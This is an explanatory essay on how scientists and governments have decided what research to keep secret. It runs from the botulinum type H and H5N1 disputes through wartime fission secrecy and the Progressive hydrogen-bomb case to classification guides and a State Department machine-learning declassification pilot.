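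The sequence came out 11 months after the CDC received the strain. If the CDC had received the strain in 2011 and worked at the same speed, it would probably have known before Arnon's papers were published that the antitoxin worked. Instead, officials spent more than two years not knowing whether the stockpiled antitoxin would work against this strain's toxin.

Withholding the sequence also hindered other laboratories. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, told NPR that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnosis worldwide, since existing tests could not identify patients poisoned by this toxin. Arnon replied to Rummel's requests by suggesting a web search for Iran and botulinum. The scientists who finally released the sequence had to work it out again from the strain. None of these critics named a patient whom the delay had harmed, so the known harm is limited to lost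 time and duplicated work.

#### Was withholding a mistake?

Arnon decided to keep the sequence out of the journal and the strain from other laboratories. The first decision was defensible given what people knew in 2013, since even the reviewer who disliked it thought immediate release was too dangerous. The second is much harder to defend, because the CDC was not a likely source of bioterrorism and its tests were the obvious way to find out whether the reason for secrecy was true. Lewis and colleagues advise caution when a hazard is uncertain, but add that information that clarifies the hazard is especially valuable in such cases.

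Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, made a similar distinction in a commentary. He praised the team for seeing the danger and the journal for warning of it without printing the sequence. But he thought the strain should have gone to other laboratories sooner, and that Arnon could have shared the sequence with them under confidential agreements. Keim suggested giving the data to a neutral third party or setting a date for compulsory release, so that scientists couldn't use secrecy against their competitors. Researchers later used a similar third-party arrangement for data on AI-designed proteins.

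Arnon had some reason to doubt that the sequence would stay secret. Anyone could request it from a state agency under California's public records law, and Arnon also worried about hackers. The team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives. When GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reported the CDC's results, the department replied that it seldom made such discoveries and had chosen to proceed carefully because there was no immediate threat. That made waiting seem harmless, but the department could not be sure without the test it was putting off.

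### How often does this happen?

By Harris's count, the US government asked the NSABB to review only six manuscripts between 2005 and mid-2016: the two papers on 1918 influenza, a study of smallpox genomes, an anthrax vaccine paper and the two on H5N1. All six were eventually published. As with type H, part of the anthrax paper's apparent danger came from doubtful science. The board thought the paper might count as dual-use research of concern as written, but that correcting its scientific flaws would probably remove most of the concern.

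Harris knew of only two manuscripts that journals had rejected in those years because they couldn't agree with the authors about removing sensitive details. One, on smallpox, came out elsewhere, so its rejection withheld nothing. The other modelled anthrax attacks.

The American Society for Microbiology told the National Academies in 2017 that about 0.04% of the manuscripts submitted to nine of its journals each year mentioned an agent covered by the dual-use policy. It reported that the share it rejected solely on dual-use grounds was 0%.

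The National Academies suggest that the numbers are so low because dangerous papers may be rare or because reviewers may be missing them. Nobody collects the figures across journals that would show which is right. A 2011 survey cited by Harris gives some reason to suspect the second, since only 11 of 127 life-science editors had any experience of reviewing a paper for security risks. The count also leaves out work that scientists never submit. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after an alarming result and published nothing.

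### Why don't the outcomes settle it?

Suppose each of the six manuscripts had the same chance $q$ of leading to a disaster that the public would have heard about by now. The chance of hearing about none is $(1-q)^6$, which is still about 5% when $q$ is 39%. By the usual statistical standard, six papers without a known disaster therefore can't rule out a risk of nearly two in five per paper. Nobody thinks the risk was that high, but that belief rests on other evidence, such as how few people try to make biological weapons. Ruling out a risk of one in a thousand in the same way would take about 3,000 disputed papers without a disaster, and one in a thousand is still a frightening chance of a pandemic.

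The calculation also assumes that people would recognise a disaster caused by a paper. Weapons programmes don't disclose which papers they used, and one that began with a paper from 2005 might still be under way. Redacting manuscripts can't prevent harm that doesn't come from a scientific finding. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because American officials had expressed so much fear of bioterrorism.

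Even if a disaster were traced to a published paper, it would be unclear what would have happened had the paper been withheld. The attacker might have found another method. Similarly, a vaccine that grew out of a published result might have come a year later without it. A board that releases a paper with a 1% chance of doing harm and a 99% chance of saving many lives may also have judged correctly even if the harm occurs.

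The botulinum case shows the value of testing the factual claim behind a decision, which doesn't require waiting for an attack. Seized documents and interviews with captured weapons-makers can show whether the weapons-makers used journals and what else they lacked. *Understanding Threats to Scientific Openness* (Petro and Relman, 2003) discussed early findings about how attackers might exploit open research. For withheld findings, it would help to know how soon someone else made the same discovery, because secrecy achieves little if a rival publishes six months later. A list of the laboratories that asked for the data and were refused would show some of the downside of withholding it. For type H, reporters pieced together part of such a list from interviews, a published letter and emails they obtained under California's records law.

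Reviewers could also write down their predictions, with a probability and a date. Simonson said that publishing the milk paper could have serious consequences, but gave neither, so no outcome could have proved the warning wrong. We could learn little from one forecast, such as a 2% chance of an attempted attack within ten years, but after a few hundred we could see whether reviewers were too fearful or too relaxed.

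### Safe, or lucky?

*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) reports that editors have almost always published influenza papers of this kind in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety precautions. As of 2017, the National Academies counted one serious biosecurity incident in the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, with training and access that no journal could supply. Supporters of openness can cite this long record to argue that attackers lack skill and organisation, so one more paper makes little difference.

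Vogel (2016), who studies science and security at Cornell University, drew the opposite lesson in *Publishing data on new disease strains draws concern of intelligence analysts*, writing that "we've been lucky so far". Vogel thought the luck could run out unless intelligence analysts got more involved in judging such research and had better resources to do it.

The record fits both views, but it supports the first only under the conditions that have held so far. If attackers have failed because they lacked skill, published papers are safe only as long as that skill stays scarce. Lewis and colleagues point out that a finding can become more dangerous when a technique it depends on becomes cheap. The 1918 papers will still be available when that happens, so the reviewers in 2005 also had to consider what later readers could do with them.

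## How did physicists and the atomic bomb project decide what to keep secret?

In 1939, when physicists began to worry about publishing dangerous results, no board existed to advise them. A few tried to arrange secrecy by letter and telegram, but failed. A year later a volunteer committee succeeded in the United States, and by 1946 American law made nearly all nuclear information secret unless the government chose to release it.

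### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a splitting atom releases particles called neutrons that split more atoms. In January 1939 he learned in New York that scientists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to Weart in *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

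In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. When the French note appeared, he felt there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. If too few are released, the reaction dies out.

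On 31 March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled Paris with a full plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual to establish credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing. Access would be controlled, with laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanging the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted the plan could work.

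Joliot cabled back that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because American newspapers had already reported related work in Washington. Szilard replied that the Washington result was harmless and that the group there had agreed to cooperate. Joliot still chose to publish. His colleagues later recalled that he disliked secrecy in principle, and that the group needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb. They also recalled that the French couldn't believe everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.

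On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). By then Columbia had given up on secrecy and released its own papers. The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Joliot's refusal ended the others' restraint because withholding results only made sense if every laboratory did it. Once one published, the rest would lose credit by waiting and protect very little. Szilard thought Columbia should hold out anyway, since Joliot would be at a disadvantage if Columbia could read his results but he couldn't read theirs. That might have worked eventually, but the number of neutrons released per fission was published within weeks. Even a perfect pact would only have delayed the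 Germans, whose chemists had taken part in the discovery of fission and knew what to investigate next.

### The Reference Committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish on it. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis already in proof. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had no reputation yet to rely on.

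In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Leo Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process. They had not seen the connection with fission, which Turner's withheld paper would have shown them.

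Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped a plan that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already promoting. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes how the plan worked. The National Research Council, a body of scientists, set up a Reference Committee to control publication in every field of possible military interest, with Breit in charge of the uranium subcommittee. When a journal editor was unsure whether to print a paper, he sent a copy to Breit, directly or through the committee's chairman. Breit usually circulated it to the subcommittee's other five members and told the editor their decision.

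No law required anyone to take part. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Some editors and scientists had reservations, but they agreed. As France was falling to the German army, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

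The committee cleared papers it considered innocuous and withheld others. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters in which John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, arranged to print the papers the journal still held. In March 1946 he listed 18, including two from early 1941 that reported the discovery of plutonium. Richard Tolman, a physicist who had just advised the army on declassification, told him that he had no legal duty to ask anyone but that a prudent editor would. Many of the papers appeared that April. Plutonium's discoverers had waited five years to publish but still received credit for the work, and two of them shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1951.

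Breit's committee succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because nearly all the authors were in one country and sent their important papers to one journal. By then they also had a common enemy, and they trusted the people asking for secrecy. These conditions would be hard to arrange in a field with many journals and rival countries.

### Did the silence mislead Germany?

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbed very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the group, finally also asked him to keep it secret.

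German physicists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Fermi had measured carbon's neutron absorption, but the result was withheld. Weart, writing in 1976, thought that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give good reasons to doubt it in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They reanalysed Walther Bothe's January 1941 test of the best graphite that German industry made in bulk. Bothe measured its absorption as 9.2 millibarns, a unit for how readily an atom captures a neutron. He and Fermi had both used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, and with the modern value the figure drops to 7.7. The figures for the American grades are between 4.1 and 5.5, and the figure for pure carbon is about 3.2.

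Most of the difference came from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly even at a few parts per million. Manufacturers couldn't remove it by heating, so they had to start from a raw material with little boron. The Americans had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. German industry had imported American coke until January 1940 and then increasingly substituted coal products. Bothe's graphite was unsuitable regardless of what anyone published.

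Fermi's own experience also counts against the story, because it shows that the 1940 measurement had not settled whether graphite would work. According to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), his test results in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's. Graphite became practical only after the Americans found the Pennsylvania coke later that year.

Secrecy may still have had some effect. To separate absorption by impurities from absorption by the carbon, Bothe burned a sample and measured how many neutrons the ash absorbed. But boron escapes during burning, which nobody understood until the 1950s, so he blamed the carbon itself. If the Americans had published their figure, he would have known that something else was wrong and might have asked for purer graphite. A colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later, though Bothe apparently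 never heard of it directly. So the Germans could have learned what was wrong from their own work, and their main difficulty was getting better coke in wartime. At most, withholding the figure made them less likely to try to get purer graphite.

### Did it alert the Soviet Union?

A halt in publication can also reveal that research has become secret. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) retells the historian David Holloway's account of Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist. Flyorov and a colleague were up for a Stalin Prize for a discovery about uranium, but a referee advised against it because foreign scientists had shown no interest. Early in 1942 Flyorov checked the American and British journals and found nothing on fission. Fermi, Szilard and other well-known physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the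 work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start building a uranium bomb at once. That October Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet bomb project.

Flyorov's inference was correct, but how much it mattered is less clear. His letter came before the decision but may not have caused it, and Soviet leaders also had spies. Breit's committee was probably not to blame, either. According to the Smyth Report, most American physicists had gone into some kind of war work, and editors had almost no papers left to refer to it. Flyorov would have noticed the missing names even without censorship. To hide the project, its scientists would have had to keep publishing harmless papers.

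### Two tests for release

After 1942 the army ran the bomb project and treated everything about it as secret, including its existence. It therefore needed rules for letting things out. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reproduces the rules that Tolman and the physicist Henry Smyth wrote for the official account, which the government released on 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki. They excluded how to construct a bomb altogether. Other information had to meet conditions of three kinds:

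1. It was important to understanding the project as a whole, or it was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or they could deduce or guess it from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or 15 competent people, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

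Quist writes that information had to pass in all three categories. But the text Quist reproduces has "or" between categories 2 and 3, which would mean that passing category 1 and either of the others was enough.

In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, asked Tolman to draft a more lasting policy. Tolman assembled a committee of seven scientists, including Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, which reported within about two weeks. The committee listed eight reasons to release information and three to withhold it. Six of the reasons for release were that it would advance either science or technology in one of three areas (general, nonmilitary nuclear and military nuclear). The other two were that people outside the project already substantially knew the information, or could readily get it by theory or minor experiments. The reasons to withhold information were that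 release would jeopardise military security or the government's patents, or weaken the American position in international discussions.

To see how the two tests differ, suppose a chemist at a uranium plant has invented a fluorine-based lubricant that resists corrosive gases. Ordinary factories could use it, but so could a foreign government building a uranium plant.

Under the Smyth rules, the lubricant passes category 1 because it would help American scientists. It fails category 2 because nobody outside the project knows the recipe or could guess it. It passes category 3 because, although it bears on making bombs, 15 chemists could probably find something similar within a year. If the lubricant must pass all three categories, it stays secret. If the "or" in the rules means that one is enough, the chemist can publish. The decision is the same whether the lubricant would save industry a thousand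 dollars or a hundred million.

Under the Tolman criteria, a reviewer would weigh the gain to general technology, and perhaps the ease of finding the recipe by experiment, against the help to a foreign weapons plant. The committee gave no weights, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree, but a large enough benefit could now outweigh some harm. The physicist John Manley, who later served as a senior reviewer, wrote in 1950 that the committee had recommended the immediate release of fluorine chemistry and manufacture, a similar case, because of their importance to industry. The lubricant would probably have been released once lawyers had dealt with the patents.

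The committee doubted that hiding science could protect the country for long. It thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that the same control would weaken the United States disastrously in perhaps twenty. Its verdict depended on a forecast of war that no physicist could make confidently. The committee also considered releasing whatever "cannot be kept secret", but decided that this was not a proper criterion. Quist doesn't give the reason, but delaying the release of a secret may be useful even if it will eventually come out.

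### Secret until released

Congress was meanwhile writing a law for atomic energy. The first draft, in December 1945, had a section called "Dissemination of Information" that made the free circulation of basic science its main principle. By April 1946, senators had renamed the section "Control of Information" and given up trying to separate basic science from technology, partly because of news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada. Groves had leaked the Canadian story. Wilson (2021) reports in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, that the law's new category of controlled information might never have existed without that leak.

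The category called Restricted Data covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the materials that fuel them, or using those materials for power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency in charge, decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Results in these fields were now "born secret", meaning they were secret from the moment they existed and stayed so unless the commission acted, whereas before the war physicists' results were public unless someone persuaded them to hold back.

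Officials found the standard for release hard to meet because they had to conclude that a fact would not help an adversary, and almost any accurate fact about reactors might help one in some way. The Act's exception in effect required the expected harm to be close to zero, so a finding with even a small risk could not be released, however large its benefit. Another clause required the Commission to encourage the exchange of ideas that science needs, but the definition of what it could release omitted this goal.

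In practice the reviewers were less strict than the wording required. The Commission kept Tolman's policy, and in 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed roughly 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. Someone probably already expected these documents to pass. The wartime project had produced hundreds of thousands of documents, and at that rate, reviewing even 200,000 would have taken more than 160 years. The Commission eased secrecy more by opening whole subjects at once, as it did in 1948 for much of physics and biology. A new Act in 1954 softened the test to "undue risk", which allows for some harm, but kept the same default.

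Neither Act made clear whether it applied to someone who had never worked for the government. In a 1947 letter, the Attorney General said Congress had probably meant it to, but admitted that applying it to private work would be difficult. The Commission forwarded the letter to Congress, which took no action.

### An article from public sources

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, for an article on nuclear secrecy. The magazine wanted to show that secrecy kept voters ignorant without stopping foreign governments. Morland, who had taken only a few science courses at university, spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing people, including government officials. From this he worked out a description of how a hydrogen bomb functions.

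The magazine sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy and asked whether it was accurate. According to Manley, the Atomic Energy Commission used to refuse to comment on general articles by outsiders, because commenting might itself reveal secrets. The department instead declared parts of the article Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

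On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction that barred *The Progressive* from publishing the technical parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. This was a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication, and he believed it was the first of its kind against an American publication. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public and that it could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches. He doubted that the secret was easy to find, because only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test.

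Judge Warren relied most on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage a free press, which a later court could put right, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The difference is real, but the argument leaves out probability, so it would justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear weapons, however little it added to the danger. Warren didn't estimate how many months the article would save a foreign programme, and he rejected a proposal for an independent panel of experts because he thought it would only produce more conflicting opinions. He did offer mediation before the injunction took effect, by a panel that would have included weapons scientists and journalists.

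Other people soon tested the government's claim of secrecy. A *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter wrote an article on hydrogen bombs after a week in public libraries. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, told MPR (1979) that the court's order forbade him even to say whether the article was accurate. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, held a contest to design a bomb from public information. The first entry the government classified would win. The magazine's side also found a weapons report that the government had declassified by mistake.

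The government also damaged its own case. To win the injunction, it filed public statements in which the Secretary of Defense and a weapons consultant confirmed that Morland's description was broadly right, which foreign readers could previously only have guessed. Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, some of whom had given evidence for the defence, complained about this to a senator, and the Department of Energy classified their letter. In *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), they argue that the article contained none of the measurements a weapon needs and that any country using it would still have needed a programme costing billions of dollars. But before the lawsuit, one of the four had told the magazine that the article might prompt someone to begin research.

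On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Hansen describing his own design. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, after a delay of more than six months. In 1980 the government announced that it would not prosecute anyone. Because it had withdrawn before the appeal court ruled, the courts never settled whether an idea that a private citizen works out from library books can lawfully be born secret.

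### Controlling what people can deduce

Both sides could cite the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine. Warren took this to show that a gifted person can find what others can't, so publishing the answer still helps the others. But a government capable of building a hydrogen bomb employs gifted physicists. The article would matter most to a country that had the factories and money but lacked the idea, and nobody named such a country.

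A similar dispute concerns gathering scattered facts. Warren thought the article dangerous partly because it brought such facts together. Manley had faced the same argument as a reviewer and replied that a reasonably active rival should be willing to collect them himself. His reply is fair for a government with a staff of analysts, but much less so for a small group without one.

A censor could try to prevent deduction by withholding the facts that lead to a secret as well as the secret itself. Manley called these facts the "buffer area" and said people disagreed about how far it should extend. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of working out a design within a year if it knows three facts, and a 1% chance if it knows fewer. A reviewer who sees the facts one at a time will find that the first two add nothing to the rival's chance and the third adds 29 percentage points. Yet the third may be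 no more sensitive than the others, and would have seemed harmless if it had come first. The reviewer can withhold it, but a scientist abroad may find it independently, as Joliot's group did in 1939. The reviewer can instead withhold all three from the start, but that suppresses useful and seemingly harmless science to prevent deductions that nobody may ever make.

In August 1946, the month the Atomic Energy Act became law, Groves's senior reviewers advised him that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to do so even for a year or two would not serve the national welfare. Measurements that take a large factory or a test explosion to obtain are easier to protect, because a rival can't work them out from published work.

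## How do classification guides turn judgment into rules?

The Tolman criteria left a lot to the reviewer's judgment, and the atomic bomb project had hundreds of thousands of documents to review. After President Truman approved the policy, General Groves ordered a guide, dated 30 March 1946, that listed what reviewers could and couldn't release. A classification guide lets an official decide once that something is secret, so that other people can apply that decision. Within months the army and its scientists disagreed about how to handle anything the guide didn't mention.

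### The army's literal reading

In April 1946 the army opened a declassification office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The head of the laboratory or company that had produced a document read it first, then picked a reviewer who knew the field. If they agreed to release it, an officer at Oak Ridge made the final decision. If they disagreed, a senior reviewer settled the disagreement. Tolman's committee had wanted the scientist who reviewed the document to have the main responsibility.

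Quist writes that the army at first applied the guide "rigidly" and refused to let anyone publish an item unless the guide specifically listed it as unclassified. Several scientists complained to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, that the guide was only meant to give broad guidance and leave the details to reviewers. They soon won, and the reviewer's judgment became an essential part of the process. The office declassified about 500 documents by the end of the year.

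The army's reading had some basis. The written procedure let an officer release a document only when the reviews "clearly indicated" that its contents were safe to release under a guide, and an officer without training in physics couldn't tell a harmless omission from a dangerous one. But nobody writing a guide in March 1946 could have listed every harmless fact in the project's files. Even a better way to clean laboratory glassware would have stayed secret if the guide didn't mention it.

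That October Groves also let the senior reviewers recommend changes to the guides, so if one reviewer found a gap, later reviewers could have a written rule to cover it. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission went further and let laboratory directors release reports themselves in fields unlikely to contain secrets.

### Who decides and who applies

Nuclear weapons information still has its own law. For other national security secrets, a small number of senior officials hold original classification authority, the power to declare information secret for the first time. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the system. In ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), agencies reported 1,661 grants of this authority.

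An official may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Subpart B—Classification* don't require the official to write down what the damage would be, but the official must be able to describe it if someone challenges the decision. Under the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need. The test concerns only harm, so the official doesn't have to find that the harm outweighs the benefits of release.

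The official then records the decision in a guide. Most other people with a security clearance can act as derivative classifiers, who mark new documents by applying a guide or copying earlier markings. They do not judge the damage themselves.

Suppose the navy has a drone called Heron that looks for submarines. An entry in Heron's guide, following the Defense Department's format, might look like this:

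| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Element of information | The greatest distance at which Heron can detect a submarine |
| Level | Secret |
| Reason | Military plans, weapons systems or operations |
| Declassify on | 1 March 2036 |
| Limits on sharing | No foreign nationals |
| Value | Commanders use the distance to decide how many drones a search needs |
| Damage | An enemy captain who knew it could stay just out of range |
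| Unclassified version | "Heron can detect submarines at long range" |

The declassification date limits how long the judgment lasts. Officials first look for a date or event within ten years, and usually can't go beyond 25. infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012) reports that in fiscal 2011 officials chose ten years or less in 70% of original classification decisions.

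The last three rows give the user some of the official's reasoning. A user who knew only that the distance is Secret could check whether a sentence in a report states it. Knowing about the enemy captain as well, the user can also recognise a sentence that reveals the distance without stating it, and has safe wording to use instead.

### One report, from draft to marking

An engineer is writing up a test of Heron. Her first paragraph says the drone detected a submarine at its maximum range of 35 kilometres. This matches the entry, so she marks the paragraph Secret, copies the date and names the guide as her source. Her second paragraph says Heron flew for nine hours, which the guide lists as unclassified. The report as a whole is Secret, because a document takes the level of its most sensitive part. A later reader can still tell from the paragraph markings what could safely go into a public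 version.

Her third paragraph says that whale calls set off false alarms. The guide doesn't mention whales, and she has no authority to classify anything on her own judgment. The Defense Department's manual requires her to refer the question to the staff who manage classification, who may find another guide that covers it. Otherwise, the question goes to an official with original classification authority. That official might worry that an enemy submarine could play recorded whale calls, or might decide that every sonar operator already knows about the problem. If the official classifies the finding in a hurry, a memo in the same table format is enough at first, but the decision must be added to the guide within a year.

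An official in serious doubt must release information, but an engineer waiting for a decision must withhold it. The model wording in the U.S. Army's *AR 380-5 Appendix G Security Classification Guide Preparation* requires users who propose a change to protect the information at the current or proposed level, whichever is higher, until someone decides. This is reasonable if answers come quickly, but if they don't, a temporary precaution can last as long as a real decision would have. Under the army's 1946 reading, the whale paragraph would have stayed secret without any scientist having to consider it.

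### When harmless items add up

In the last two paragraphs, the engineer writes that the drones flew parallel tracks 60 kilometres apart and that the search left no gaps. The guide lists search routes and coverage as unclassified. But a submarine halfway between two tracks is 30 kilometres from each, so drones that leave no gaps must be able to detect it from at least that far away. Together, the two paragraphs come close to revealing the detection distance, which is Secret.

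Officials call this classification by compilation. Under the eCFR rules, the engineer can mark the combination herself if the guide already covers it. If the combination reveals something new that might need protection, she has to send it to an official with original classification authority. The Defense Department's manual warns officials not to classify a collection merely because it holds a lot of information. The collection has to reveal something that its parts don't, and the official has to be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

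Some experts think officials should never need this rule. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argues, much as Manley did, that an adversary can collect the facts too, so classifying the collection protects nothing. He relies on a Department of Energy rule, which he calls the "keystone" principle, that when a secret is divided into pieces, at least one piece must be classified from the start. For Heron, that means classifying either the spacing of the tracks or the fact that the search left no gaps. This protects the distance better than marking one report, because the two facts might otherwise appear in separate documents whose writers never see each other's work.

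Quist also argues that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, and that any number of zeros still adds up to zero. This holds for unrelated facts but not for Heron, where the damage comes from an inference that needs both facts. He would reply that one of the two was never harmless. That is consistent, but it means an official can't call a fact harmless without knowing what else is public or soon will be. A guide with only 20 unclassified items contains 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. An official can check the obvious ones but will miss some.

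Quist allows one exception. A compiler who uses expertise to select the facts that matter, or adds critical comments, has created new information, which officials can classify. He would not extend this exception to a clerk who spent months assembling a list, even if the list saved an adversary a great deal of work.

### More than a thousand copies of each decision

ISOO used to count both kinds of decision every year. The fiscal 2004 figures come from its *Report to the President 2004*. *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)* (Price, 2015) and *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (Price, 2017) reproduced the later ones.

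| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 351,150 | 15,294,087 | 44 |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 77,515,636 | 1,656 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55,206,368 | 1,407 |

The number of officials with original classification authority also fell, from 4,007 in 2004 to 2,362 in 2011 and 1,661 in 2024, and others now repeat each of their judgments more often. The ratio of repeated to original judgments is only rough, because users also apply decisions from earlier years. The counts may also be inflated. In fiscal 2024 one agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but ISOO's inspectors found that most were email replies or forwards.

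ISOO wrote in its fiscal 2018 report that it had begun a multi-year project to reform its data collection. Its fiscal 2024 report contains no count of decisions.

If an official sets a level too high in a classification guide, everyone who applies the guide correctly repeats the error, so it matters far more than a mistake by one user. The regulations require agencies to review their guides at least every five years and allow anyone with authorised access to the information to challenge a marking in writing. But a derivative classifier who thinks an entry sets the level too high must follow it until someone with authority changes it.

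### What inspectors found

In fiscal 2024 ISOO examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found defects in eight. Two lacked a signature or the right official's name, two didn't give a classification level for every item, and one didn't properly specify when secrecy would end. The other three gave no specific reason for secrecy or were so vague that they left the decision to the user. These three are the most worrying, because users have neither the authority nor the training to make the original judgment.

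Inspectors also visited five agencies and read 161 classified documents. About 55 of them (34%) had errors or discrepancies. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Other documents misstated how long the information should stay classified, who had classified it, or on what basis. Many of these are paperwork errors and don't show that the information should have been public. But a reader who can't trace a marking to its source can't check whether it was right. ISOO also looks for documents marked too high or too low, but didn't report how many it found.

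The 34% isn't an estimate for the whole government. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets, and inspectors had trouble finding documents to read. At one agency, the guide met the requirements, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. The agency's four officials with original classification authority had not made a decision in nearly 15 years.

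### Teaching software from past decisions

Software can help with the clerical part. ISOO recommends email marking tools that let users choose from preset classification levels and sources. It is harder for software to read a document and decide whether it should stay secret.

The US State Department has tried this on its cables, the formal reports that embassies send home. Agencies must declassify historically valuable records after 25 years unless a review finds grounds for an exemption. According to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the number of cables was becoming too large for people to read, so in 2022 the department began a three-month test.

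The developers trained a machine-learning model to reproduce decisions that human reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 on cables from 1995 and 1996, rather than translating a guide into code. The model puts each cable into one of three groups: confidently declassify, confidently keep secret, or send to a person. The American Historical Association noted that the algorithm doesn't understand the information it sorts. On more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the model agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time and cut manual work by up to 63%, a department official told Government Executive (2023). Another official, Eric Stein, put the agreement at 97% and said some of the remaining disagreements came from faulty data, according to Federal News Network. The system cost about $400,000 to develop.

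A single agreement rate can make a model look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other. If reviewers release 95 of every 100 cables, a program that releases everything will agree with them 95% of the time and protect no secrets. The department's checks on the 1998 cables are more useful because they separate the two decisions. According to slides published by the National Academies, people rechecked 1,587 cables that the model had declassified and 1,427 that it had kept secret. They agreed with 99.9% of the decisions to declassify but only 86.9% of the decisions to keep cables secret.

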